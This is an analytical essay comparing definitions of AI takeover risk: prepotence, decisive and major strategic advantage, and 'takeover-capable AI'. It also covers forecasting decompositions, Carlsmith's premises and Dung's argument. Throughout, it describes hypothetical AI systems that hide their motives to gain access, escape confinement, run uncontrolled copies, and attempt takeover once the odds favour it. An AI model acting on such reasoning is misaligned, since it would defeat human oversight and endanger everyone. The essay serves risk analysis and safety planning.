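Critch and Krueger define prepotence for AI, so the internet and the fossil-fuel economy don't qualify as they stand. Both systems are still good tests of the definition's two clauses because their effects are familiar.

The internet probably fails the impact clause. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, place it in the latest of five technological transformations since 1770, and find that none had as broad an impact as the industrial revolution as a whole. Critch says one might argue that the internet is transformative, so it could pass on the lower reading. It fails the unstoppability clause on either reading, because if everyone agreed, network operators could switch off their equipment and nobody would switch it back on. This is true even though nobody owns the internet and, as Critch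 and Krueger note, it would not be easy to shut down by legitimate means.

Doing so would cause enormous harm, and the definition does not say how much that matters. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change "practically irreversible" if, among other cases, undoing it would be extremely harmful. They use electricity as an example because abandoning it would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Critch thinks humanity could probably give up electricity if everyone wanted to, so it is stoppable by his test. Yet he also names dependence as a major way for an AI technology to become prepotent. These two positions are consistent only if people no longer count as able to stop a technology once the harm from stopping it passes some limit. Anyone using the definition should state that limit. The least disputable one would exclude any way of stopping the AI that would itself wipe out humanity.

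The fossil-fuel economy does better on impact. It meets the lower reading because coal and steam power began the industrial revolution, but it arguably falls short of the literal one because humanity had already transformed much of the Earth by farming. It fails the unstoppability clause. Critch says that if every human agreed now to stop climate change, "we would succeed". Some of the warming would remain, but being able to halt the process is enough to fail the clause. Decades of failed negotiations don't change this, because they show only that people have not agreed.

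Fast self-replicating software is harder to classify. Suppose a program copies itself onto every networked computer in a day and does nothing else. It fails the impact clause, because filling hard drives would not have an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. It also fails the unstoppability clause, because if everyone agreed, people could turn off the machines, erase them and restart from clean copies, however long that took. Critch and Krueger's example of replication involves consuming physical resources, which software can't do unless it controls machinery.

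If the program did control machinery, like the earlier example that infects industrial controllers, it might act so fast that the damage was complete before anyone could respond. There would then be nothing left to stop, so whether the program counted as prepotent would depend on whether people could reverse the damage. If society collapsed for good, the program would meet both clauses.

A benevolent AI can also be prepotent. Critch imagines one that builds infrastructure around the world to look after everyone's health and education, perhaps forever. It meets the impact clause if its work changes the world as much as humanity has. It meets the unstoppability clause because people could not end its work even if they all wanted to. They could only redirect it, for example by asking for more hospitals or fewer schools. This AI is not MPAI, because humanity survives.

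Whether an AI is prepotent can depend on why it would shut down if all humans asked it to. If its design guaranteed the shutdown, people could stop it and it would not be prepotent, however powerful it was. If it merely happened to grant such requests and could change its policy, people would depend on its continuing to do so and could not be said to be able to stop it themselves.

### Objections to the definition

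The assumption of unanimity seems unrealistic, because eight billion people are unlikely to all agree and some would profit from an AI that others wanted to stop. An AI might therefore be unstoppable in practice long before it was prepotent. For example, if stopping a system required nine-tenths of humanity to act together and a third refused, nobody would stop it even though it was not prepotent. In that case, a planner who used prepotence as a deadline would be too late.

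The best reply is that assuming unanimity separates what people are able to do from what they can agree to do. While an AI is still stoppable in principle, arguments, elections and treaties might bring enough people together to stop it. Once it is prepotent, persuasion can't help. The reply is sound, but it means that prepotence marks the last possible moment to act and is a poor warning. A forecaster who needs a warning should set a lower threshold, such as an AI that no coalition of governments that might realistically form could stop. The test suggested earlier for gradual disempowerment, whether people could take decisions back if most of them wanted to, is lower in the same way.

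Prepotence is also hard to test for, because the definition concerns what would happen if people deployed the AI. An AI locked in a laboratory could already be prepotent, and the only conclusive test would be to deploy it. A commenter on the forum post *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* raised the related question of whether you would basically need to know how to build a dangerous AI to judge whether publicly available algorithms and hardware could be combined into one.

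Safety judgements often concern events nobody wants to observe. An engineer can estimate the load that would bring down a bridge without bringing it down, and it may also be possible to identify what a developer would need to build prepotent AI without knowing the full design. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* describes a proposal in the report to find criteria for the capacities a group would need, which regulators could use in audits. For now this is only a proposal, without the kind of tested theory that engineers have for materials. The definition of prepotent AI also leaves out details that a comparable theory would need, including what access the AI would have once deployed and how certain its success must be. A forecaster has to supply both, and should also say whether the milestone is the existence of a prepotent AI or its deployment, since the two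 could be years apart.

Some readers doubt that prepotence can be avoided, because a treaty preventing anyone from ever building prepotent AI would need an enforcer so powerful that it would be prepotent itself. But under the unanimity clause, a treaty enforced by human inspectors and governments would not be prepotent, since humanity could stop it by agreeing to repeal it. It would become prepotent only if people handed enforcement to AI systems that they could no longer remove. This answers the logical objection, though people might still fail to negotiate or enforce such a treaty.

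Others think people should build a prepotent AI on purpose. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he knows many people who believe humanity's best chance is a machine powerful enough to control the Earth and protect people from themselves. He understands the reasoning but considers the plan very dangerous, because everyone dies if the builders "aim and miss". He would rather people kept control of the conditions they need to survive, so that they can correct mistakes gradually. He also worries that if ten laboratories were working on a safe takeover of the world, one might wrongly conclude that it had succeeded.

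Critch's argument shows that an error with prepotent AI would be uniquely hard to repair, but not that a world without such an AI is safer overall. Competing states and companies might still destroy humanity by other means, or create a prepotent AI by accident. Choosing between the plans would require comparing the chance that a deliberately built protector fails with the chance that people fail without one, and Critch estimates neither. But the burden of proof should fall on those who want to build the protector, because people who decline to build it can still change their minds.

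## Takeover-capable AI, a threshold defined by the odds of success

The definition of prepotent AI doesn't specify how likely the AI must be to succeed or whether people would have other AI systems on their side. Definitions of takeover-capable AI address both questions. An AI is takeover-capable if its attempt to take over the world would have a substantial chance of success under stated conditions. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is an older and stricter idea.

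### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages that are enough for an AI to "achieve complete world domination". Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) describes how an AI could gain one through a "hard takeoff", in which it grows to superhuman intelligence in a relatively short time and people can no longer control it. Such an AI would have no equals, so there would be no need to consider its rivals or exact odds of success, but both matter a great deal if AI improves more slowly.

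Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner has to withstand every later attack. An AI that could exterminate humanity only by destroying itself would therefore have no decisive advantage, so a definition of dangerous AI that requires one would exclude it.

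History has no clear example of such a takeover. In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men defeated millions. Others objected that the Spanish had accidentally brought diseases to which they were immune, and that many local rebels had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied some years later that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. If he is right, a definition of takeover-capable AI shouldn't require the AI to win alone.

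The participant who suggested the Spanish conquests also proposed the example of the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. The reply was that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so it could have survived losing a few cities and might have overrun the rest of Europe in response. Pimpale adds in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that senior American officers did argue for a preventive war, but Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill. It is still unclear whether the United States had a decisive advantage that it chose not to use, or never had one.

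Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition too broad to apply and proposes a narrower one. An actor has a decisive advantage if it can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has while it continues to develop its own, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. Against a nuclear power, the actor would have to remove the victim's ability or will to strike back, or make sure that retaliation did no harm it cared about. A laboratory that could build an advanced new weapon but could not stop a single submarine from launching its missiles might still back down.

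Political will probably doesn't belong in the definition. Pimpale gives the example of a plague that kills 99% of people and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might be willing to release it, but a democratic government would not. If political will counts, the same AI could give a decisive advantage to one owner but not another, and a change of government could move the milestone even if the technology stayed the same. A measure of capacity should separate the ability to dominate from the willingness to use it, as Bostrom did.

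### How much the rivals matter

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses capability levels to show how an AI system's advantage depends on what its rivals have. If the best AI today is at level 1, a level-30 system might easily dominate opponents who still had level 1 but have no decisive advantage over opponents at level 29. The paper suggests that an actor would need a lead of something like level 30 over level 15, and gives reasons to doubt that anyone is as likely to get it as supporters of a race believe. A leader could pull away if each generation of AI designed much better algorithms for the next and the gains did not soon shrink, but competitors could steal the leader's work.

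Pimpale expects current methods to take months or years, not hours, to go from human-level AI to something far beyond it. Several projects could be improving quickly at the same time, and none would have a huge lead. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued in Grace's reading group that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a decisive advantage would probably require a fast and unexpected jump. One possibility was a sudden change in what counts as a valuable resource, so that a company went from having 0.01% of the world's resources to having 90%.

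Strategists also apply the term to countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a state's decisive advantage as the ability to secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. Some writers believe a country could gain this advantage if it alone had AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Rivals who agreed might risk nuclear war to prevent that monopoly. In this version, the state ends up with the power and uses the AI as a tool, so the AI needs no goals of its own.

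### Sotala's weaker threshold

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposed a lower bar, the "major strategic advantage". An AI has one if its technology and other advantages are enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, even if they aren't enough for it to take over. Sotala defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill at least ten million people. An AI that released a pathogen, killed fifty million people and was then shut down would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

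AI systems that are far from superintelligent could also meet the lower threshold. Sotala argues that an AI needs only certain "crucial capabilities", focusing on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good it must be at any of them depends on the world's defences. Human-level intelligence may be enough, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without being unusually clever. Even a crude program with the authority to launch those missiles would therefore have a major strategic advantage.

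Ten million deaths would be about one person in eight hundred. The survivors could still govern themselves, so a major advantage is not a disempowerment milestone. But it covers gradual disempowerment, which a test of military victory would miss. Sotala includes a scenario in which companies and governments hand over functions to AI systems until the systems make all the decisions. A forecaster who used a major advantage as her milestone would also count many disasters from which humanity would recover.

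### A one in four chance, with no rivals

In a 2025 online discussion with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a commenter restated his definition of "takeover-capable AI" as an AI that would have more than a 25% chance of taking over if it were motivated to try and no other actor had powerful AI. Indirect routes also counted. The AI could escape and build a more powerful AI under its own control, which then took over, or it could help its developers seize power or work with an adversary of the United States.

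The commenter objected that whether an AI met the definition depended mostly on the assumption about rivals. Suppose a company has a good chatbot in 2025 and everyone else is somehow barred from ever having powerful AI. The chatbot can't conquer anything, but the company can keep improving it, and fifteen years later it may be the only organisation with automated scientists and automated weapons. The company's chance of taking over might well be above one in four, almost entirely because of its monopoly. By this definition the 2025 chatbot may already have been takeover-capable, which makes the definition useless as a milestone.

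Greenblatt agreed that his notion was problematic and made the situation hard to reason about. The commenter suggested requiring that the AI systems themselves have the 25% chance and themselves hold power at the end, though they could have human helpers, including people who wrongly believed that the AI was helping them. This change would clearly exclude the systems of 2025. It would also exclude an AI that could make one person permanent ruler of the world and then obey that person, although such a regime would disempower everybody else. Anyone who adopts the change therefore needs a separate milestone for AI-enabled coups.

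### Two tests based on what would go wrong

The commenter also proposed replacing the definition with two questions: when would it be catastrophic for an adversary to steal the model, and when would it be catastrophic for the model to seek power without effective control? Answering either question requires a comparison, so the commenter described two imaginary worlds to compare for each.

For theft, the two worlds differ in a single event. In one, the leading AI developers immediately get security good enough to protect all their future models. In the other, a thief takes their current models first, and the developers then get the same security. Write R for the probability that somebody, human or machine, takes over the world with the help of AI. Theft is catastrophic if R is significantly higher in the second world, for example at least twice as high:

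R(stolen now, secure afterwards) ≥ 2 × R(secure from now on).

Suppose the risk of a takeover is 3% if no one steals the current models and 4% if someone does. The models would then be of little use to a thief who wants to take over. If theft would instead raise the risk from 3% to 7%, the models meet the threshold for takeover-capable AI.

The commenter had to assume good security afterwards because no company has it. *Against racing to AGI* reports that AI companies were generally thought to reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, and that a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5. If thieves are going to steal next year's better model anyway, losing this year's model hardly changes the outcome, so every theft would count as harmless under the test. Comparing permanent security with a theft followed by ordinary security would have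 the opposite problem. The world with the theft would be much more dangerous even if the current model were worthless to thieves, because they could steal later ones.

The test for power-seeking compares the risk of takeover in two scenarios. In the first, developers immediately become good enough at judging the danger that they never again deploy a model when doing so would leave them worse off. In the second, they acquire the same judgement six months later. A power-seeking, uncontrolled model is catastrophic if the delay at least doubles that risk. The commenter deliberately gave the developers better judgement rather than better alignment methods. Developers who lack a safe model that can compete may have to choose between deploying a dangerous one and losing to somebody who does, and the scenarios would exclude that problem if developers could align every model.

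These tests have an advantage over a bare percentage because they correspond to decisions about how heavily to guard a model and whether to release it. Their weakness is that they require the risk to at least double. A theft that raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% would count as catastrophic, but one that raised it from 40% to 70% would not. If the risk is already above 50%, it cannot double, so no theft could qualify. A forecaster could fix this by also counting any increase above a fixed size, such as five percentage points.

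Another problem with the six-month comparison is that it covers whatever developers would deploy during those months, so a harmless current model can meet the threshold because a dangerous successor is due within that period. This helps planners who want early warning, but it confuses anyone who wants to know what the current model can do.

Greenblatt had considered notions like these and rejected them as even worse to think about. That is understandable, because each test requires two probabilities for worlds that nobody will observe. If each estimate could be off by a factor of two, a true ratio of 2 could come out anywhere between 0.5 and 8. Errors that affect both worlds equally would cancel, but the tests still require more precision than most forecasters have.

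### When governments could no longer prevent it

Greenblatt then offered a definition he preferred. An AI is takeover-capable once plausible interventions on known human-controlled institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. Before that point, someone who discovers the danger can still tell the world and expect that to help. Afterwards, a warning helps much less, and governments and other institutions cannot influence what happens as easily.

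An AI meets this definition if it could take over autonomously even if outsiders intervened, or if a group of people could use it to take over almost at once and then resist any intervention. Suppose copies of a model are secretly running on OpenAI's computers outside the company's control. The model does not meet the first condition if governments could defeat its takeover attempt by forcing OpenAI to improve its security and controls substantially.

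This definition is close to the threshold that prepotence lacked. Critch and Krueger assume that all of humanity agrees to stop the AI, whereas Greenblatt assumes only the measures that institutions might plausibly take in the time available. The revised definition also drops the hypothetical monopoly, so rival AI systems count if institutions could realistically use them against the takeover attempt.

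The commenter asked what plausible intervention could stop China from having more than a 25% chance of takeover if no other country could build powerful AI. Preventing a determined state from ever building powerful AI would be extremely difficult, because it could develop its own supply chains and put its factories and data centres underground. So either delay alone had to count as prevention, or "plausible" had to include some very drastic measures. Otherwise China would already qualify, and the earlier objection would apply again.

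Greenblatt replied that he meant delay to count. He was trying to identify the point at which even aggressive intervention by many parties might come too late. The example is then no longer a problem for the definition, since other countries could surely have delayed a Chinese programme in 2025, at least by sabotage. But a state that was certain to dominate the world in twenty years, and that others could slow down but never stop, would not yet be takeover-capable either. With delay included, the definition measures how long people can still intervene to some effect, even though a series of successful delays might end in defeat.

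The wording leaves the forecaster with several choices. "A few months" could mean two or nine, though governments that took a year to agree on a response would be too late under either reading. She also has to decide how long a delay must last to count as prevention. A week's interruption shouldn't count if the AI then carries on as before, but five years probably should, because people could use the time to build better defences. The wording also replaces the 25% with the word "plausible".

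### Where to set the probability

One reason to set a high bar is that no sensible actor would attempt a takeover that would probably fail. A participant in Grace's reading group doubted that the United States would have accepted a 50% chance of destruction for a 50% chance of ruling the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the factors that deter people from such gambles would not apply to an AI. People are wary of staking all their capital on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that valued twice the capital twice as much might take the bet.

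Sotala gives a reason why an AI might act at much worse odds. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance after another year of preparation, but there is a 90% chance that a rival AI will act first during that year and leave it no chance. Waiting gives it a 6% chance of success (0.1 × 60%), so it does better to act now. Under a 25% threshold, this AI would not count as takeover-capable when it tried to take over. Sotala imagines many such systems attacking in desperation, and some of them doing catastrophic damage before people contain them.

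Several attempts that are each unlikely to succeed can together pose a large risk. If five AI systems each have an independent 20% chance of taking over, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, although none of them reaches the threshold. But a forecaster's 20% may reflect her uncertainty about the world's defences. She may think there is a 20% chance that they have a fatal gap, which any of the five systems would find. In that case all five succeed or all fail, and the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 20%. Most real situations would fall between these two cases, and a failed attempt would also make people more alert. A definition should therefore state whether the threshold applies to one attempt or to all the attempts in a given period.

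How much the choice of threshold changes the date depends on how quickly the odds improve. If an AI's chance of success is 1% now and doubles every year, it will reach 16% after four years, 32% after five and 64% after six. Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% then delays the milestone by about a year, and lowering it from 25% to 1% brings the milestone forward by almost five.

A 25% threshold is reasonable for forecasting because there should be some visible evidence of the capability at that level, whereas nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. But it is much too high as a deadline for safety work, because few people would accept even a 5% chance of permanently losing control of the world. Planners should first decide how much risk they would accept, then publish the forecast date for that threshold alongside the date for 25%.

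The table compares the main definitions. "AI-assisted takeover" includes takeovers by people using AI.

| Definition | Probability bar | Rivals assumed | Who ends up holding power | A system it classifies oddly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom) | None stated; "sufficient" suggests near certainty | Whoever exists at the time | The AI | An AI that could kill everyone, but only by destroying itself, does not qualify |
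| Decisive advantage with political will (Pimpale) | None stated | Whoever exists at the time | Any actor able and willing to halt its rivals' progress | An AI that can design a selective plague qualifies in a terrorist group's hands but not in a democracy's |
| Major strategic advantage (Sotala) | None stated; a catastrophic risk is enough | Whoever exists at the time | Possibly nobody | A crude program with authority to launch nuclear missiles qualifies |
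| Takeover-capable AI, as first restated | More than 25% | None with powerful AI | The AI, its developers or a hostile state | A chatbot of 2025 may qualify, because its owner has a monopoly |
| The same, with the AI holding power | More than 25% | None with powerful AI | The AI | An AI that could make one person permanent world ruler, and would obey him, does not qualify |
| Theft test | Risk at least doubles, for example | Other developers, with their future models secure | Whoever carries out an AI-assisted takeover | No model qualifies if the risk without theft is already above 50% |
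| Power-seeking test | Risk at least doubles, for example | Whoever exists at the time | Whoever carries out an AI-assisted takeover | A harmless model qualifies if a dangerous successor is due within six months |
| Takeover-capable AI, as Greenblatt revised it | A "plausible" takeover | Whatever institutions could plausibly bring to bear within a few months | The AI, or people using it | An AI programme that others can delay for years but never stop does not qualify |

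## Separating capability from opportunity, motive and the event itself

An AI could meet any of these definitions and still never take over the world. Its developers might keep it on sealed machines, it might have no reason to try, or it might try and fail. Anyone forecasting a takeover has to account for these possibilities, but someone forecasting only the capability doesn't. It is therefore consistent to expect takeover-capable AI within ten years and to think a takeover unlikely this century.

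### The four factors

Capability means that an AI meeting the chosen threshold exists. Opportunity is the access, permissions, resources and setting that let the AI use its capability. Motive is whatever would lead the AI, or the people directing it, to attempt a takeover. The event is disempowerment itself, which happens only if an attempt succeeds against everything people and other AI systems do to stop it. For a takeover by a given date, the four combine as

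P(disempowerment) = P(capable) × P(opportunity, given capable) × P(attempt, given both) × P(success, given an attempt).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 50% chance that capable AI will exist by 2045. If it does, she gives it a 60% chance of getting the access it needs, a 30% chance of making an attempt if it gets access, and a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries. Out of a thousand possible futures, capable AI exists in 500, gets access in 300, makes an attempt in 90 and succeeds in 45. Her probability of disempowerment is therefore 4.5%, less than a tenth of her probability that capable AI will exist.

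The product covers only takeovers by AI that meets the threshold. It leaves out gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a takeover attempt, and takeovers by AI below the threshold that succeed by luck. Every step must also happen by the forecast date. AI that first becomes capable in November 2045 has little time to gain access and take over before the year ends, so a forecaster who expects capability to come late should assign lower probabilities to the other steps.

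She also has to make those factors consistent with her definition of capability. If the definition already assumes ordinary commercial access, the opportunity factor should cover only the chance that the AI actually gets that access. Otherwise she counts the same obstacles twice. If "capable" means having at least a 25% chance of success, she can't set the success factor at 2% unless she can explain how a real attempt would differ from the one in her definition.

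A forecaster can expect capability to come early and still think catastrophe unlikely. One forecaster might give the four factors probabilities of 90%, 50%, 10% and 50%, which multiply to 2.25%. Another might give 5%, 90%, 90% and 90%, which multiply to about 3.6%. The first is almost sure that capable AI is coming, yet she thinks takeover less likely than the second does. If she moved her date for capability up to 2030, she would expect people to have less time to prepare, but she might still expect nobody to attempt a takeover.

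AI capable of taking over has to exist before it can do so, so anyone who gives a 10% chance to such a takeover by 2045 must give at least a 10% chance to that capability existing by then. The takeover forecast sets a minimum for the capability forecast but no maximum.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk with a longer chain of the same kind, in which each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would lead to.

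Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) to assess the same premises. Carlsmith published their May 2023 forecasts in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% | Capability |
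| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | Opportunity |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | Motive |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Motive |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | Event |
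| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | None |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the separate premises multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his total to more than 10%, but did not give new probabilities for each premise.

Carlsmith's premises match the four factors only roughly. Premise 1 is about capability, but its threshold is lower than the ability to disempower humanity, so his 65% for that premise is not a forecast of takeover-capable AI. An APS system might be the world's best hacker and still be unable to overpower humanity. Premise 5 covers both whether any of these systems can overpower humanity and whether that happens.

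Premise 2 mostly concerns opportunity, because people with strong incentives will probably build such systems and use them. Premise 4 is about attempts, though an attempt that does a trillion dollars of damage has already partly succeeded. Premise 6 is a judgement about how bad the event would be, so a forecaster of disempowerment should leave it out. Without it, Carlsmith's original figure is 5.4%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) also separates disempowerment from catastrophe when it regroups his premises.

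Grouping the premises by factor shows where the two sets of forecasts differ. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for capability and opportunity. For motive, premises 3 and 4 together come to 26% for Carlsmith and about 15% for them. The largest gap is in the event, at 40% against 5%. Multiplying the superforecasters' first five figures gives about a 0.5% chance of disempowerment, a tenth of Carlsmith's, although they thought APS systems more likely to be feasible than he did. (Asked directly about all six premises together, they gave 1%, more than the 0.2% their separate answers imply.)

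Carlsmith's reasons for giving premise 5 only 40% also concern what happens after an attempt begins. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far short of humans losing control. People might contain the systems responsible, recall products, pass laws and agree on international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. These responses might fail if AI improved too quickly, or if careful developers kept losing business to reckless ones.

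All of these numbers are uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also excluded cases in which people use AI to seize power, so his total is too low for anyone who counts a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship as disempowerment.

Splitting an argument into premises may push estimates down. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith asked how people would avoid a catastrophe, when he could have asked how they would reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. If reaching that state took five steps, each with a 90% chance of success given the ones before, the probability of reaching it would be 59%. Carlsmith tested for this bias by reducing his argument to three premises and still got about 5%, but he admits that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six. Forecasters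 can guard against the bias by also estimating the overall probability directly and explaining any large difference between the two estimates.

### Dung's argument and the meaning of "capable"

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His first premise is that people will be able to build AI capable of this by then. He doesn't think it would have to be superintelligent, because AI that surpassed people in a few powerful fields could also work without rest, share information almost instantly and run as hundreds of thousands of copies. He expects larger versions of today's language models to reach that level, though he calls this part of the argument tentative.

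The second premise is that people will build such AI if they can. Companies and armies have strong reasons to want it, and once one developer has it, cheaper computing and leaked ideas will let many others build it too. Dung's third premise is that some of this AI will be misaligned, meaning that it won't try to do what its designers want. Nobody knows how to specify human goals completely or make a model pursue them in every situation, and the premise holds if even one of those developers fails to do so.

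The fourth premise is that some misaligned AI with this capability will try to disempower humanity. Dung supports this with the familiar point that resources help with almost any goal, and adds that taking control would stop people from interfering. The fifth premise is that an AI that can disempower humanity and tries to will succeed by 2100.

That last step is true almost by definition, because Dung counts an AI as capable only if it would succeed whenever it tried, much as Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating him at chess. Only the timing could make the step false, for instance if the AI acted in 2099 and won in 2101. The step fails under a weaker definition such as Greenblatt's original 25% threshold, which an AI could meet and still lose three times out of four.

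The probability of disempowerment depends heavily on what "capable" means. A reader might give the first four premises 80%, 90%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, so the probability that all four are true is about 40%. If "capable" means assured of success, her probability of disempowerment by this route is also about 40%. If she means AI that only just reaches the 25% threshold, it is about 10%. She can't use the easier threshold to make the first premise likely and then switch to the harder one to make the last premise true.

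Dung avoids this inconsistency by stating the strong sense openly, but that sense makes his first premise much harder to support. Speed, tirelessness and numerous copies would make AI a formidable opponent, but they don't show that it would be certain to win. The strong sense also makes opportunity part of capability, since an AI that couldn't get out of a sealed machine would not succeed if it tried to disempower humanity.

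Dung's reliance on many developers creates another difficulty. More developers make it likelier that one builds misaligned AI, but that AI may then have more rivals to defeat. Two systems that have incompatible goals can't both be assured of success. Dung replies that aligned AI would stop misaligned AI only under several optimistic assumptions, including that the first developer is responsible and that its AI can restrain everyone else's. He may be right that people can't count on such protection, but even an unreliable defence would make the misaligned AI's success uncertain, and the last step of his argument would then no longer follow.

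### Why motive depends on the odds

A forecaster has to estimate each factor assuming the earlier ones hold. This is hardest for motive and success, because an AI that weighs consequences is more likely to attempt a takeover when it expects to win.

In a later essay, Carlsmith described what it takes for an AI to seek power against people's wishes. Its plans have to drive its behaviour, it has to stick to them, and it has to consider seizing power as an option. It must also care about outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to benefit from hacking into more computers. Finally, it has to judge seizing power to be better overall than its best alternative. Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to produce AIs that meet most of these conditions, because companies want AI that can run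 long projects, but he is much less sure about the last one.

He illustrates it with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company and go on the run. She has to weigh the money against her present life, her reluctance to lie and steal, and an even chance of failing. Let V be the value to her of the money, I her reluctance, F the harm of failing, N the value of keeping her job and p her chance of success. In a simple version of the comparison, she steals if

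p(V − I) − (1 − p)F > N.

With made-up values of 10 for V, 2 for I, 6 for F and 4 for N, theft is worth 1 to her at even odds, less than the 4 she gets from staying in her job, so she stays. At a 90% chance of success, theft is worth 6.6 and she steals. She switches at about 71%, with no change in her character. Similarly, an AI with fixed goals could behave well for years and then attempt a takeover once its chance of success was high enough.

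The forecaster who gave 30% to an attempt and 50% to success could be badly underestimating the risk. Her 50% might be an average of two equally likely situations. In one, defences are weak, and the AI has a 55% chance of trying and a 90% chance of succeeding if it tries. In the other, defences are strong, and those chances are 5% and 10%. The average chance of an attempt is still 30%, but nearly all attempts happen when defences are weak, so 83% of them succeed. Her probability of disempowerment should therefore be 7.5%, not 4.5%. The formula is correct, but its last factor is the success rate of attempts that actually happen, not of every attempt an AI might make.

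An AI may also be more likely to act when its odds are poor. Sotala's desperate AI, for example, acts despite poor odds because a rival is about to overtake it. If most attempts were of that kind, the success rate among attempts would be lower than the average chance of success.

Opportunity also depends on motive and capability. Developers give more access to systems they trust, so an AI that hides its motive may get access that they would refuse to an openly hostile one. A capable AI might also create its own opportunity by breaking through the measures meant to confine it.

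Carlsmith thinks classic arguments about AI risk avoid most of this complexity by assuming a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. As p approaches 1, the consequences of failure no longer matter. I shrinks too, because an AI with many routes to power can probably find one it isn't reluctant to take. The comparison then reduces to V > N, and even a slight preference for being in control is enough. He thinks a single AI could plausibly gain such an advantage if progress were extremely fast. But somewhat weaker AI systems would already be in use by then, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the stronger one.

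Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how people could avoid what he calls a "global vulnerability condition". In this condition, people stay in control only because they actively restrict AI systems' options, because the systems choose not to seize power, or through some combination of the two. AI has the capability but lacks the opportunity until the restrictions stop working, after which people depend on its motives alone. Either stage could serve as a milestone, and forecasters should say which one they mean, because good security could delay the second by years.

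### Whether behaviour changes once takeover is possible

AI safety researchers disagree about how far evidence from weaker systems will apply to AI that can take over. Some expect AI behaviour to change sharply at that point, because an AI that can't take over has a strong reason to behave well, whatever its goals, and loses that reason once it can. They compare testing an AI beforehand to letting a would-be dictator practise on a small town, where the residents can still throw him out.

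Other researchers expect AI to take on more responsibility over many generations, from tasks that take minutes to managing whole teams. To surprise people at the end, the systems would have to hide their aims perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at everything else. These researchers think it far more likely that people would see a series of increasingly large failures and have several chances to respond.

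The first group replies that a company can see failures without fixing them. Under commercial pressure, it may reduce a fault only until the product is usable again, and what remains may be harder to detect. However much its monitoring improves, the decisive test comes when the AI is able to take over, and nobody can repeat that test after failing it.

No earlier test fully reproduces the temptation to attempt a takeover, but how much this matters depends on how quickly the odds of success improve. If they rise slowly from 1% to 10% to 40%, systems that have little to lose, or that overestimate themselves, will probably try early and fail, and people would learn something about motive from those attempts. If the odds jump from almost nothing to near certainty between one model and the next, the good behaviour of earlier models is very little evidence of how the next one will behave. A forecaster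 who bases her attempt factor on today's systems is assuming that the odds will rise slowly, and should state that assumption.

### Would capable AI rather trade?

Some critics accept that AI will become very powerful and have aims of its own, but doubt that it would choose to fight. War is expensive and risky, and an AI that started one would face other AI systems as well as people. It could instead sell its work, get rich legally and buy what it wanted. The critics add that people usually trade with strangers, even though most people don't share most strangers' aims. Standard economic models explain war by its costs and by bargaining failures, and don't predict it merely because two sides want different things.

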